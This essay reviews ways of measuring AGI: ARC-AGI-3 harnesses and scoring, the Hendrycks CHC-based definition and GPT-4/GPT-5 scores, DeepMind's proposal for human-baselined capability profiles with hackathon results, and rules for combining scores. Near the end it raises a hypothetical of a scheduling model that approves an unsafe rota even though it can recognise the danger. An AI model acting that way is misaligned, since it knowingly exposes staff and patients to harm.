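A more elaborate harness can improve a model's play further. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema, in which the model writes a program that predicts what the game will do. The harness checks the program against everything that has happened so far, uses it to search for a good plan, and stops the plan as soon as a prediction fails. On the public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% with Anthropic's own coding software and 99.2% with Schema. When Zeng and colleagues removed the check that stops a failing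 plan, Claude Opus 4.8's score on the ten hardest games fell from 72.9% to 52.4%.

Results on the public games need caution, because developers can study the games in advance. ARC Prize has even released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying recorded human moves. But scores on the private competition games, where entrants have nine hours on a single graphics card and no internet access, also differ widely between systems that use the same model. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports a score of 16.53% with the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, while *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56% with the same model. Frieder also compressed the model and used a version with further training, so the harness was not the only difference. He credits the result to many complementary choices rather than any one component.

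Banwait also found that the format in which a model receives the game can affect how well it plays. When he gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of LS20 as a table of 4,096 numbers, it used at least 200 actions without finishing. When he gave it a picture of the same board, it finished in 12 to 24 actions, close to the human baseline of about ten. He ran this comparison only once, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, a model that cannot interpret the board may appear unable to learn the game.

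### Testing the model or the whole system

ARC Prize originally kept special harnesses off its official leaderboard. It argued that people who know the games can build their own understanding into a harness, so a high score would partly measure the engineers' intelligence. A harness may also help only on certain games. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game, but left it at 0% on another.

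The provider adapter is less open to this objection because its features are meant for long tasks in general. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both the adapter and the standard harness. The standard harness compares companies' models under identical, minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to win under them. The adapter measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer intended it to have.

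Burnell and colleagues argue for testing only whole systems. They say isolating the model is becoming impractical, since companies often do not disclose how their systems work and the parts may not be separable. A score for the model alone would also be a poor guide to how the system performs in use. But they warn that tools can replace the ability being tested. For example, if a system can look up historical events on the internet, a history quiz no longer measures its memory.

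ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure how efficiently a player learns from experience. A harness that preserves the player's own experience supports that learning, whereas one that contains hints about the games replaces some of it. The human participants could remember their earlier moves and ideas without writing a note after every turn, so the adapter score is the fairer comparison with people, although it describes a system and not a model by itself.

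Programming tools are harder to classify. In another experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to navigate, fight and predict the guards' patrols. Astra needed no hints from engineers, but the human participants had no code or even a scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

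The standard harness remains the better way to compare models because it still separates the leading ones. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are about 20 percentage points apart on it. With their adapters, they are only 2.5 points apart, and the benchmark is close to saturation.

### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

ARC Prize had defined beating the benchmark as matching human efficiency on unfamiliar games, and it accepted that Astra had done so. It declined to call the model an AGI, and co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Its reason was that the games are much simpler than the real world. They have fixed rules, actions that always have the same result in the same situation, and a definite goal for every level. A person starting a business or caring for a sick relative may have none of these.

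A high score also doesn't show how a model became good at such games. Developers could train it on many generated imitations of them. ARC Prize considers this a form of overfitting and suspects that something similar happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2. The private games make such training less effective but cannot rule it out. If a model were trained this way, its score would reflect long practice at this kind of game as well as the ability to learn something new.

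Because of this refusal, ARC Prize could be accused of raising the standard whenever a machine does well. It followed ARC-AGI-1 with a harder version and then with a different kind of test, and Faisal reports that it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. ARC Prize replies that the series measures the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI, which changes as AI improves. On this view, failing a test is stronger evidence against AGI than passing is for it, because a machine that passes may still fall short of humans in other ways.

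The record mostly supports ARC Prize. It warned at launch, before Astra's success, that a top score would not prove AGI, and its later changes to the scoring and harnesses made high scores easier to get. But it was less cautious about what low scores meant. When it released its human data, ARC Prize wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Astra's result removed that evidence, so anyone who still holds that AGI has not arrived needs to point to a different gap.

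The approach could eventually support a claim of AGI, but only indirectly, if designers kept searching for things that people learn easily and machines do not, and no longer found any. ARC-AGI-4 may depart from that search, because ARC Prize intends it to test the ability to invent new ideas. Members of the public solved every game in ARC-AGI-3, but many people may never have an idea that is new to the world. If ordinary people cannot solve the new tasks either, a machine's failure would not show that it lacks an ability they have.

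## How is a capability profile built from human intelligence tests?

A capability profile starts from a list of human abilities and tests a machine on each one, whereas ARC Prize looks for gaps between people and machines with one kind of task at a time. The result depends heavily on which abilities are on the list. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted theirs from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results.

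### Three levels of ability

CHC theory arranges abilities in three levels. The lowest contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as repeating a string of digits or estimating the length of a line. The middle level groups these into broad abilities, such as working memory and visual processing. The top level is a single general factor, g, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others.

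Psychologists found these groups by giving many tests to the same people and studying the correlations between their scores. Suppose a few hundred people take tests of vocabulary, history, mental rotation and mazes. Vocabulary and history correlate at 0.7, and so do mental rotation and mazes, while every other pair correlates at 0.3. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few hidden dimensions, called factors, that could produce this pattern.

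Each test has a "loading" on a factor, a number that measures how closely the test and the factor are related. If two tests share only one factor, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings on it. A general factor on which all four tests had a loading of 0.55 would make every pair correlate at about 0.55 × 0.55, or 0.3. That accounts for the weak correlations but leaves 0.4 of the strong ones unexplained, so the analyst adds one factor shared only by vocabulary and history, and another shared only by mental rotation and mazes. The result is a miniature version of CHC theory, with four narrow abilities, two broad ones and g.

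The British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed g in 1904. Raymond Cattell later distinguished fluid ability, which people use to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ability, which draws on what they have learned. His student John Horn added further broad abilities in the 1960s. In 1993 John Carroll published a survey of more than 460 datasets of test scores, school marks and similar records, and arranged the abilities he found in three levels. CHC theory combines Carroll's scheme with Cattell and Horn's. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals had moved towards the CHC categories by the 2000s.

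### What psychologists dispute

The theory's founders disagreed about g, its top level. Carroll accepted it, but Horn did not. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations between tests do not prove that g exists, because many small, independent abilities could produce the same pattern if each test drew on a different mixture of them.

Psychologists also disagree about how to group the abilities below g. In 2005 Wendy Johnson and Thomas Bouchard found that an older model, which divides abilities into verbal and perceptual, fitted their data better than Cattell's or Carroll's. They then proposed a model with four levels instead of three.

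The dispute over g has little effect on the AGI score, because Hendrycks and colleagues simply add up ten domain scores instead of using g. The dispute over how to group abilities matters more, because each domain counts for a tenth of the total. Three of the ten domains concern memory. A classification with only one memory domain would give memory less weight, so a system that could not store new memories would lose fewer points.

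### The ten domains

Each domain covers a number of narrower abilities, which a tester checks with specific tasks.

| Domain (10% each) | Example task |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the continent most threatened by desertification |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document several pages long |
| Mathematics | Calculate the chance that more passengers turn up than a plane has seats |
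| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper who picks up a can of crisps knows that they are mouldy |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film straight after watching it |
| Long-term memory storage | Encrypt a message with a cipher learned two days earlier |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute |
| Visual processing | Pick out the flat pattern that cannot fold into a given cube |
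| Auditory processing | Decide whether two drum rhythms are the same |
| Speed | Close all the tabs in a browser window as quickly as possible |

The domains follow CHC theory loosely. The speed domain, for example, combines two of CHC's broad abilities with part of a third. Hendrycks and colleagues also included skills for which they name no CHC counterpart, such as speaking in a natural voice and not making up facts. Social skills have no domain of their own. Recognising a facial expression counts as visual processing, for example, and working out what another person believes counts as reasoning.

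Hendrycks and colleagues weight all ten domains equally, though they accept that other weightings could be reasonable. Tests of on-the-spot reasoning are good predictors of people's performance on other mental tests, but the researchers argue that the same may not be true of AI systems, so they give that domain no extra weight. The weights within domains are also a matter of judgement. For example, transcribing speech is worth 4% of the total, twice as much as calculus.

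A system gets no extra credit for exceeding the required standard. The hardest mathematics tasks are school competition problems and university-level calculus and probability. The AGI Society lists a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, but this result could not raise its mathematics score above the maximum of 10%, which GPT-5 had already reached.

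### Inside on-the-spot reasoning

On-the-spot reasoning, which is close to Cattell's fluid ability, means solving new problems that a person cannot handle by habit or a learned routine. Hendrycks and colleagues divide it into five parts.

| Part | Weight | Standard for full marks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction: draw the conclusion that must follow | 2% | 86% on the LogiQA 2.0 benchmark | 0% | 2% |
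| Induction: find the rule behind a pattern | 4% | 90th percentile of people, in both pictures and words | 0% | 2% |
| Theory of mind: work out what others know or believe | 2% | Human-level scores on two benchmarks | 0% | 2% |
| Planning: find steps that lead to a goal | 1% | 90% on two benchmarks | 0% | 1% |
| Adaptation: discover a rule and notice when it changes | 1% | Fewer than 15 errors on a card-sorting test | 0% | 0% |
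| Total | 10% | | 0% | 7% |

The induction test uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out which shape completes a pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues keep two private sets of these puzzles, each in a picture version and a verbal one. For each version, they average the system's percentiles relative to people on the two sets. An average below the 50th percentile earns 0%, one from the 50th up to the 90th earns 1%, and a higher one earns 2%.

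GPT-5 probably earned both of its induction points on the verbal version. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, who also co-wrote "A Definition of AGI", and Laura Hiscott report that the leading models did worse than most people on the picture puzzles but better than most when given the same puzzles in words. They suspect that the models had trouble seeing the puzzles rather than reasoning about them. In another experiment they describe, an engineer enlarged some ARC puzzles without changing their logic, and the models' performance dropped sharply.

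Poor vision can therefore lower a system's score in several domains. Outside the visual processing domain, at least 6% of the total score depends on images, with 2% for induction and 4% for visual working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities depend on one another and that some tasks test them in combination. A low score therefore shows that a system cannot do the tasks, but it does not always show which ability is lacking.

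The adaptation point depends on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as matching colour or shape. The tester says only whether each choice is right. Later the rule changes without warning, and the player has to find the new one.

### Tasks without a fixed dataset

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and leave a human grader to decide whether a system can do them. Their definition is "not an automatic evaluation nor a dataset". They often name a benchmark as evidence, but its role varies. A score of 86% on LogiQA 2.0 is enough to earn the deduction points, provided the grader checks that the system has not memorised the answers. In theory of mind, the benchmark scores are a minimum, so a system that reaches them could still fail if it made obvious mistakes elsewhere. For some tasks, such as holding a natural conversation or drawing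 a labelled diagram of an elephant, the grader has only examples as a guide.

This approach should help the definition last. If a benchmark becomes saturated or its questions leak into training data, graders can switch to a better one without changing what they are trying to measure. Developers also cannot raise the score simply by training on the published examples, because graders may ask questions they do not cover.

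The disadvantage is that two graders may give the same system different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and expect people to publish their own estimates, which others can judge. But outsiders cannot repeat the induction test exactly, because the puzzles are private. Many of the marks are also all-or-nothing. A grader who finds a system's voice slightly robotic may deduct 2%, and a system that can do four of the five visual perception tasks gets the same 2% as a system that can do only one.

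A few such decisions could change a total by several points. They would not account for the 30-point difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but they could easily determine whether a future system scores 97% or 100%.

### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published their scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). The scores don't cover models released in 2026.

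| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

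The first version of the paper gives GPT-5's total as 58% in some places and 57% in others. The difference comes from working memory, which is listed as 5% in the summary table although its parts add up to 4%.

A third of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4 came from seeing and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 could not do. Most of the rest came from reasoning and mathematics. The two models scored the same on speed and on both kinds of long-term memory. Both were fast at reading, writing and arithmetic, but GPT-5 was slow with images and sound, and any time it spent "thinking" about a simple task counted against it.

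GPT-5 missed some thresholds by much less than others. The visual reasoning tasks require a score above 80% on SPACE, a benchmark of spatial puzzles. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of it, up from 43.8% for GPT-4o a year earlier, while people averaged 88.9%. To meet the standard for not making up facts, a system must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30%.

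### Capability contortions

Many people use AI systems for projects that last weeks, which seems inconsistent with a score of zero for storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to capability contortions, in which strengths in some areas compensate for weaknesses in others.

Their main example is the context window, the amount of material a model can take into account at once. If a user pastes in last week's messages, the model can answer questions about them as though it remembered the conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues classify this as working memory, because the model has stored nothing and will need the same messages again next time. They argue that this method takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails when a task depends on weeks of experience. One alternative they suggest is a module that adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that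 determine its behaviour, as the model gains experience.

Internet search is another contortion that can hide two weaknesses. A model may be unable to recall reliably what it learned in training, and it may have no lasting record of its own experiences. Looking up a historical date helps with the first problem but not the second.

The grading rules are meant to expose such workarounds. The tester presents a story, a face or a phone number and asks about it in a new session, typically after the system has had 48 hours' worth of other experiences, though some tasks use a week. The tester also switches off external tools, as in the test for made-up facts. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that people who mistake these workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI is likely to arrive.

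### Does a machine have to do it the human way?

Critics object that an intelligent machine might work very differently from a person. The forum post *a bad definition of agi* (2025) argues that a definition should consider what a mind can think, regardless of how it does so. It gives the example of the wolf-like creatures in Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which think together in packs. One animal alone is no cleverer than a wolf, but a pack of four or five is as intelligent as a person. An AI made of several simple parts could likewise be as capable as a person, yet fail if a tester disconnected some of them.

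The post also questions what Hendrycks and colleagues count as a contortion. Modern models often reason step by step in writing before they answer, which uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic. That looks like a contortion, but GPT-5 took the tests in a mode that allowed it. The post argues that cost cannot be the deciding factor, because training a language model is itself an expensive workaround.

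The inconsistency described in the post is real, and the grading rules contain others. Hendrycks and colleagues allow internet search for questions about current affairs. They also award points for generating images based only on the result, although they recognise that a machine does this by direct computation, while a person imagines a picture or uses tools to draw it.

The example of the pack is less convincing, because the rules exclude *external* tools, not parts of the system. An AI with several components could keep all of them, such as the memory module that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. But it is hard to decide what counts as external. A searchable diary that comes with the product could be classified either way, and the choice could affect up to 10% of the total score.

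The objection to long context windows is that they stop working over weeks, which does not depend on how people think. A grader could test this by giving a system months of material and checking whether it remembers as well as a person would. If it did, the practical reason for excluding long context windows would no longer apply. Even then, a high score would not establish that the system had the ability the test was designed to measure in people.

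### What 100% would mean

A typical graduate would not score 100%, even though the definition refers to a "well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a perfect score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area tested. Full marks for induction require a result in the top tenth of the population. For science, a system needs the top grade in at least two of three Advanced Placement exams, which American students take at secondary school. The speed tests require only the average performance of a well-educated adult. A system could therefore outperform most graduates in every domain and still fall short of AGI by this definition.

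The tests also favour people who know English and American culture. The reading and writing domain covers English spelling and grammar, and the sample questions on current affairs include the name of the US president, so a well-educated person who spoke only Finnish would do badly. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adapting the tests to other languages and cultures.

The definition excludes physical skills. The closest task it tests is moving a mouse pointer, which can be done with a virtual mouse. A system could therefore score 100% and still be unable to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

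### Forecasts and the models of 2026

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that a score of 100% was "unlikely in the next year", because of unsolved problems such as made-up facts and the inability to keep learning. That year has passed, and nobody appears to have published a score for a 2026 model. The project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Nothing contradicts the forecast, but no new score confirms it. The forecast was also cautious, because a system that failed a single task would miss 100%.

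Some of the gaps have probably narrowed. Hendrycks and colleagues relate the card-sorting test to ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra generally needed fewer actions than the human baseline. A system that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game so efficiently could probably also pass the card-sorting test, but that test is worth only 1%. ARC-AGI-3's games do not test long-term memory storage, which is worth 10%.

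Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Even with full marks for everything else, such a model would need more than half the points for long-term memory storage. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary research and engineering to close most of the other gaps, but think memory will require a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024. In a later note on the essay, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in these dates, but he gave no new scores.

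## How would a profile be measured against a sample of people?

Hendrycks and colleagues judge AI systems against thresholds they set in advance, such as 86% on a logic benchmark. In a March 2026 paper, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose giving people the same tests as an AI system and seeing where its results fall among theirs. The paper does not score any AI system, and even the human results in its charts are hypothetical.

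### Ten faculties

CHC theory relies on correlations among test scores. Burnell and colleagues drew more widely on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, which also use laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. They arrived at eight basic faculties and two composite ones, which require several basic faculties at once. A tenant negotiating rent, for example, has to notice the landlord's tone, remember earlier offers, work out what the landlord wants and avoid blurting out the highest rent they can afford.

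| Faculty | What it covers | Closest domains in Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sounds and text | Visual and auditory processing, reading |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | Writing, parts of several others |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | None of its own |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills from experience or teaching | Long-term memory storage, part of on-the-spot reasoning |
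| Memory | Keeping and retrieving information, including general knowledge | General knowledge, long-term memory storage and retrieval |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | On-the-spot reasoning, mathematics |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | None of its own |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting habits, switching between tasks | Working memory, part of on-the-spot reasoning |
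| Problem solving (composite) | Finding solutions in a particular subject or situation | Mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning |
| Social cognition (composite) | Understanding people and responding appropriately | None of its own |

Attention involves concentrating on a task while still noticing unexpected events, as when a driver listening to directions sees a child step into the road. Metacognition includes calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy. If a well-calibrated system is 80% confident about each of 100 answers, about 80 will be right. Social cognition brings together skills that Hendrycks and colleagues place in other domains, such as reading facial expressions. It also includes persuasion and deception, which Burnell and colleagues note could be harmful, so a higher score is not always better.

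"A Definition of AGI" counts speed as one of its ten domains, but Burnell and colleagues treat it separately because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as thinking. They would still measure it for every faculty, because a self-driving car that recognises hazards accurately but too late is not much use.

The list describes what a system can do but not how. A system that remembers last month by rereading its old messages could therefore earn a good memory score if it remembers as well as people do. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, would call this method a capability contortion.

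### From test scores to percentiles

Burnell and colleagues propose testing the AI system, giving the same tests to people, and then plotting the system's position among them for each faculty. Each task should target a specific ability, so that a failure points to a particular weakness. The tasks should also vary in format, because a system might do well on multiple-choice questions but badly when it has to write its own answers. An independent third party should check the private tasks and the results.

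People and machines should get the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. This is difficult partly because a language model receives text directly as data, while a person has to recognise letters on a page. Burnell and colleagues handle this difference by asking that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

Burnell and colleagues propose a sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. This is a compromise between two aims. They want to capture the full range of human ability, which calls for a broad sample, but they also want to know how systems will cope with real situations, many of which require knowledge that people gain through schooling and adult life. They do not say which country or countries the sample should represent.

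Because a percentile counts only the people a system outperforms, the tasks have to vary in difficulty. Suppose 90 out of 100 people get full marks on an easy test. A system that also gets full marks outperforms only ten people, so it would be at the 10th percentile.

Someone also has to combine the task scores within each faculty. Burnell and colleagues mention adding up the results or using item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and test difficulty on a common scale. The way scores are combined can change whether the system or a typical person comes out ahead. Suppose the forgetful mathematician scores 98% on general knowledge and 0% on recent events, while a typical person scores 40% and 80%. If the two tests count equally, the system averages 49% and the person 60%. If knowledge counts twice as much, the system averages 65% and the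 person 53%. The profile would then not show the system's amnesia, because general knowledge and memory for events belong to the same faculty.

### Three hypothetical profiles

According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the human median in at least one faculty will probably struggle in some real situations, even if it is superhuman at everything else. A system above the median in all ten faculties is likely to do well in many situations. This is a demanding standard, since few people are above average at everything.

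The most demanding of the three results is the 99th percentile in every faculty. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to equal or beat the best person in each faculty instead, but the best score in a sample is hard to estimate reliably because it can depend on one exceptional participant. Even the 99th percentile requires many participants, because in a sample of 100 only one person scores above it.

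They ask for a "large sample" but don't say how large. With 100 people, chance differences in who took part could easily move an average system's percentile by ten points in either direction. With 1,000 people, the margin would be about three points.

The paper names other sources of uncertainty that a larger sample would not remove. Badly worded or repetitive tasks make results less informative. The tests may also lack construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For example, a planning test that requires a lot of arithmetic may partly measure arithmetic. AI systems can also give different answers to the same question, so a single attempt may be misleading. Burnell and colleagues propose reporting a margin of uncertainty with every score, so that readers can tell whether a difference between a system and the human sample is meaningful.

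### What the Kaggle hackathon produced

Good private tests did not exist for much of this list, and the paper identifies large gaps in tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. To help fill them, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, held a hackathon on those four faculties and executive functions from 17 March to 16 April 2026. Burnell and colleagues announced a prize pool of $200,000, with two prizes of $10,000 for each of the five faculties and four grand prizes of $25,000.

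The results came out on 1 June, according to nocode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. One grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether AI models recognise their own uncertainty. The piece also reports complaints on the forum Hacker News that another grand-prize winner had submitted AI-generated work. It treats the accusation as proven but offers no evidence beyond the forum discussion. A test written by AI could still be good, and checking its tasks and trying them on people would show whether it is.

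The blogger zxsimon, a winner of one of the executive-functions prizes, explains in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* how two entrants built Turn Bench, a collection of simple games. In the farm games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, so the player may have to abandon a plan. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. Its output acknowledged the mistake but also included the line "I must finish what I started", and it kept building.

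The battle games resemble Pokémon: each side has three creatures, and the player must discover which types are strong against which. Qwen3-30B, a small open model, found a good match-up on its third turn but kept testing its other creatures. By the time it settled on a strategy, around turn 13, the game had reversed the strengths and weaknesses, and the model did not explore again. zxsimon attributes this to both poor working memory and a lack of flexibility, which shows how hard it is to measure one ability separately, even in a simple game.

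Five people tried the battle games and found them trivial, which suggests the models had a real weakness. But five people are too few for a useful percentile, because each person a system outperformed would raise its percentile by 20 points.

Another entry tested planning with staff rotas. Lothian (2026), in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, asked models to assign employees to between 105 and 3,360 shift slots, and compared their answers with the best possible schedule, calculated by optimisation software. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100 out of 100 on the small problems and 53.8 on the large ones. GPT-5.4 fell from 97.7 to 31.2. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than GPT-5.4 on the small problems, at 88.1, but higher on the large ones, at 47.6.

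Lothian reports no human scores, and people might not do better than Gemini, since few could fill thousands of slots well without software. Gemini's score of 53.8 might put it at the 99th percentile or well below the median, depending on how people did under the same conditions.

Some hackathon entries also tested metacognition. *Prajna-Bench* (2026) gave seven models 100 questions each and repeated the test three times. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.58. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) has 452 items in five main tasks, one for each of the hackathon's faculties, and every item also tests how well the model monitors itself. During the hackathon, the developers added a sixth task that tests how a model adjusts its choices to stated rewards and penalties.

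zxsimon had considered a similar idea, because a model that states its confidence may not act on it. Suppose a model can skip a question, or answer it and win $1 if it is right but lose $4 if it is wrong. A model trying to win as much as possible should answer only if it is more than 80% sure. Its decisions would then reveal its confidence better than a stated figure, though only if it understood the bet and cared about the imaginary money.

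These entries are useful parts of a future profile, but they cannot simply be combined into one because their scores use different scales and cover different models.

### Human comparisons since the hackathon

By early December 2026, no published profile seemed to have placed an AI system within a representative human sample for all ten faculties. Some researchers had used the list of faculties more loosely. *Gubernaut* (2026), for example, describes software that regulates the simulated emotions of AI agents. It includes a chart that resembles a capability profile but shows what kind of contribution the software makes to each faculty, not how well any system performs. The software made agents less reactive in 15 of 16 comparisons under social stress, a result the paper describes as "short of a human-baselined score".

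*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a newer Google DeepMind benchmark co-authored by Burnell, does include people. It tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to get every variant right on every repeated attempt. Burnell and colleagues had warned about this inconsistency, and a profile based on single attempts would have missed most of it.

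Four people tried the original question in each group without calculators, internet access or AI. People were right 80.3% of the time on the initial 315 questions. The researchers then removed any question that fewer than three of the four people solved. *Humanity's First Exam* reports human accuracy of 90.8% on the remaining 136. The leading models did better than a typical person on a single attempt, even though this selection favoured people. The researchers also selected against the models by keeping only questions that at least one of five AI models got wrong at least once.

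The stricter figure of 85.8% has no human equivalent, because no participant had to answer the same question repeatedly or solve all its variants. People would make mistakes too, since only 86 of the 136 questions had correct answers from all four participants. The researchers attributed every miss to human error, not ambiguous wording.

Nearly three-quarters of the models' wrong answers involved visual perception, so a full profile might well show a weakness there. But only four people answered each question, with no stated attempt to make the sample representative of the population, so their results cannot provide the distribution needed to calculate percentiles.

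### Why tests of real use are still necessary

A measured profile would not be enough to decide whether to use a system for a particular job. Burnell and colleagues call it "absolutely critical" to test a system on the actual work it will do. They think faculty tests can help explain why a system fails and how to improve it, while tests of real work are better for deciding whether to deploy it and predicting its economic effects.

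Rota planning illustrates the difference. A model's poor performance on large scheduling problems might not matter if the hospital let it use the kind of optimisation software that Lothian used to find the best schedules. The hospital would still need to know whether the model detects that two nurses have swapped shifts, or requests help when nobody is available for a night shift. Some of this depends on what Burnell and colleagues call propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. For example, a model might approve an unsafe rota even if it can recognise that it is unsafe.

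The framework assumes that weaknesses in the ten faculties lead to failures in real work. A system that plans badly will plausibly struggle with long projects, but Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to demonstrate such links. As zxsimon points out, decades of research connect people's test results with their success at work, but little comparable evidence exists for language models. The same doubt applies to Turn Bench, whose creators have not shown that a model that abandons a doomed farm will also abandon a doomed software project.

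## How are many scores combined into one number?

A profile of ten scores is awkward to quote or to plot over several years, so researchers often reduce it to one number, which depends on the rule they choose. In the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 earned 90%, 100%, 100%, 70%, 40%, 0%, 40%, 40%, 60% and 30% of the available marks in the ten domains. The 0% is for storing long-term memories. The table shows the results of three rules, first with these scores and then with a slightly higher score for memory storage.

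| Rule | GPT-5 | With 1% for storage | With 10% for storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: add the scores and divide by ten | 57 | 57 | 58 |
| Geometric mean: multiply the scores and take the tenth root | 0 | 39 | 49 |
| Minimum: take the lowest score | 0 | 1 | 10 |

With the arithmetic mean, ten extra points in mathematics make up for ten lost points in memory. With the geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving another, but nothing can make up for a zero. With the minimum, strength in one ability never makes up for weakness in another.

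The best rule for combining scores depends on how the abilities work together. If each of ten jobs needed a different ability, a system with GPT-5's profile could do some of them well, and the arithmetic mean would be a fair summary. If every job needed all ten abilities, a system that could not remember anything would fail at all of them, and a score near zero would be more accurate. Most real work falls between these two cases.

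### A score that penalises gaps

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean exaggerates progress because human abilities depend on one another. Reasoning, for example, relies on working memory. Fourati does not choose a single alternative but averages over a whole family of rules:

AGI(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

- s₁ to sₙ are the scores, from 0 to 100, and n is how many there are.
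- p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still.

A system that scores 90 and 10 in two domains gets 50 at p = 1, 30 at p = 0 and 18 at p = −1, while a system that scores 50 in both gets 50 at every p. Fourati's final measure, the coherence score, is the average of AGI(p) as p runs from −1 to 1, so a system can score high only if it does well under both lenient and strict rules.

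| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Fourati used the older total of 58 for GPT-5.

The table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16, although the true value is 0, because Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks so that the formula always works. If the replacement were 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39 and its coherence score about 36 instead of 24, with no change in what the model can do. The coherence score is also very sensitive to small improvements near zero. In Fourati's hypothetical example, a successor that scores 30% for memory storage and otherwise matches GPT-5 would have an arithmetic mean only three points higher, but its coherence score would more than double, to about 55.

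To support the measure, Fourati notes that GPT-5's coherence score of 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% or 18% depending on the version of the model. This is weak evidence because a benchmark's percentages depend on how hard its designers make the puzzles, so there is no reason to expect them to match a coherence score.

It is also hard to decide where to apply the strict rule, because each of the ten domain scores is itself a sum of smaller parts. When Fourati combined the parts of on-the-spot reasoning with a weighted geometric mean, GPT-5's reasoning score fell from 70% to 19%, because the model had failed the card-sorting task. Its auditory processing score fell from 60% to nearly zero. Fourati takes this as a sign that even the coherence score is too generous. But anyone who divides abilities finely enough will find a zero in almost every profile,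 including those of people. For example, many well-educated adults cannot keep a musical beat, yet few people would say they lack general intelligence.

The measure is still useful as a warning, because a large difference between a system's arithmetic mean and its coherence score shows that its profile is uneven. Fourati recommends publishing both and accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

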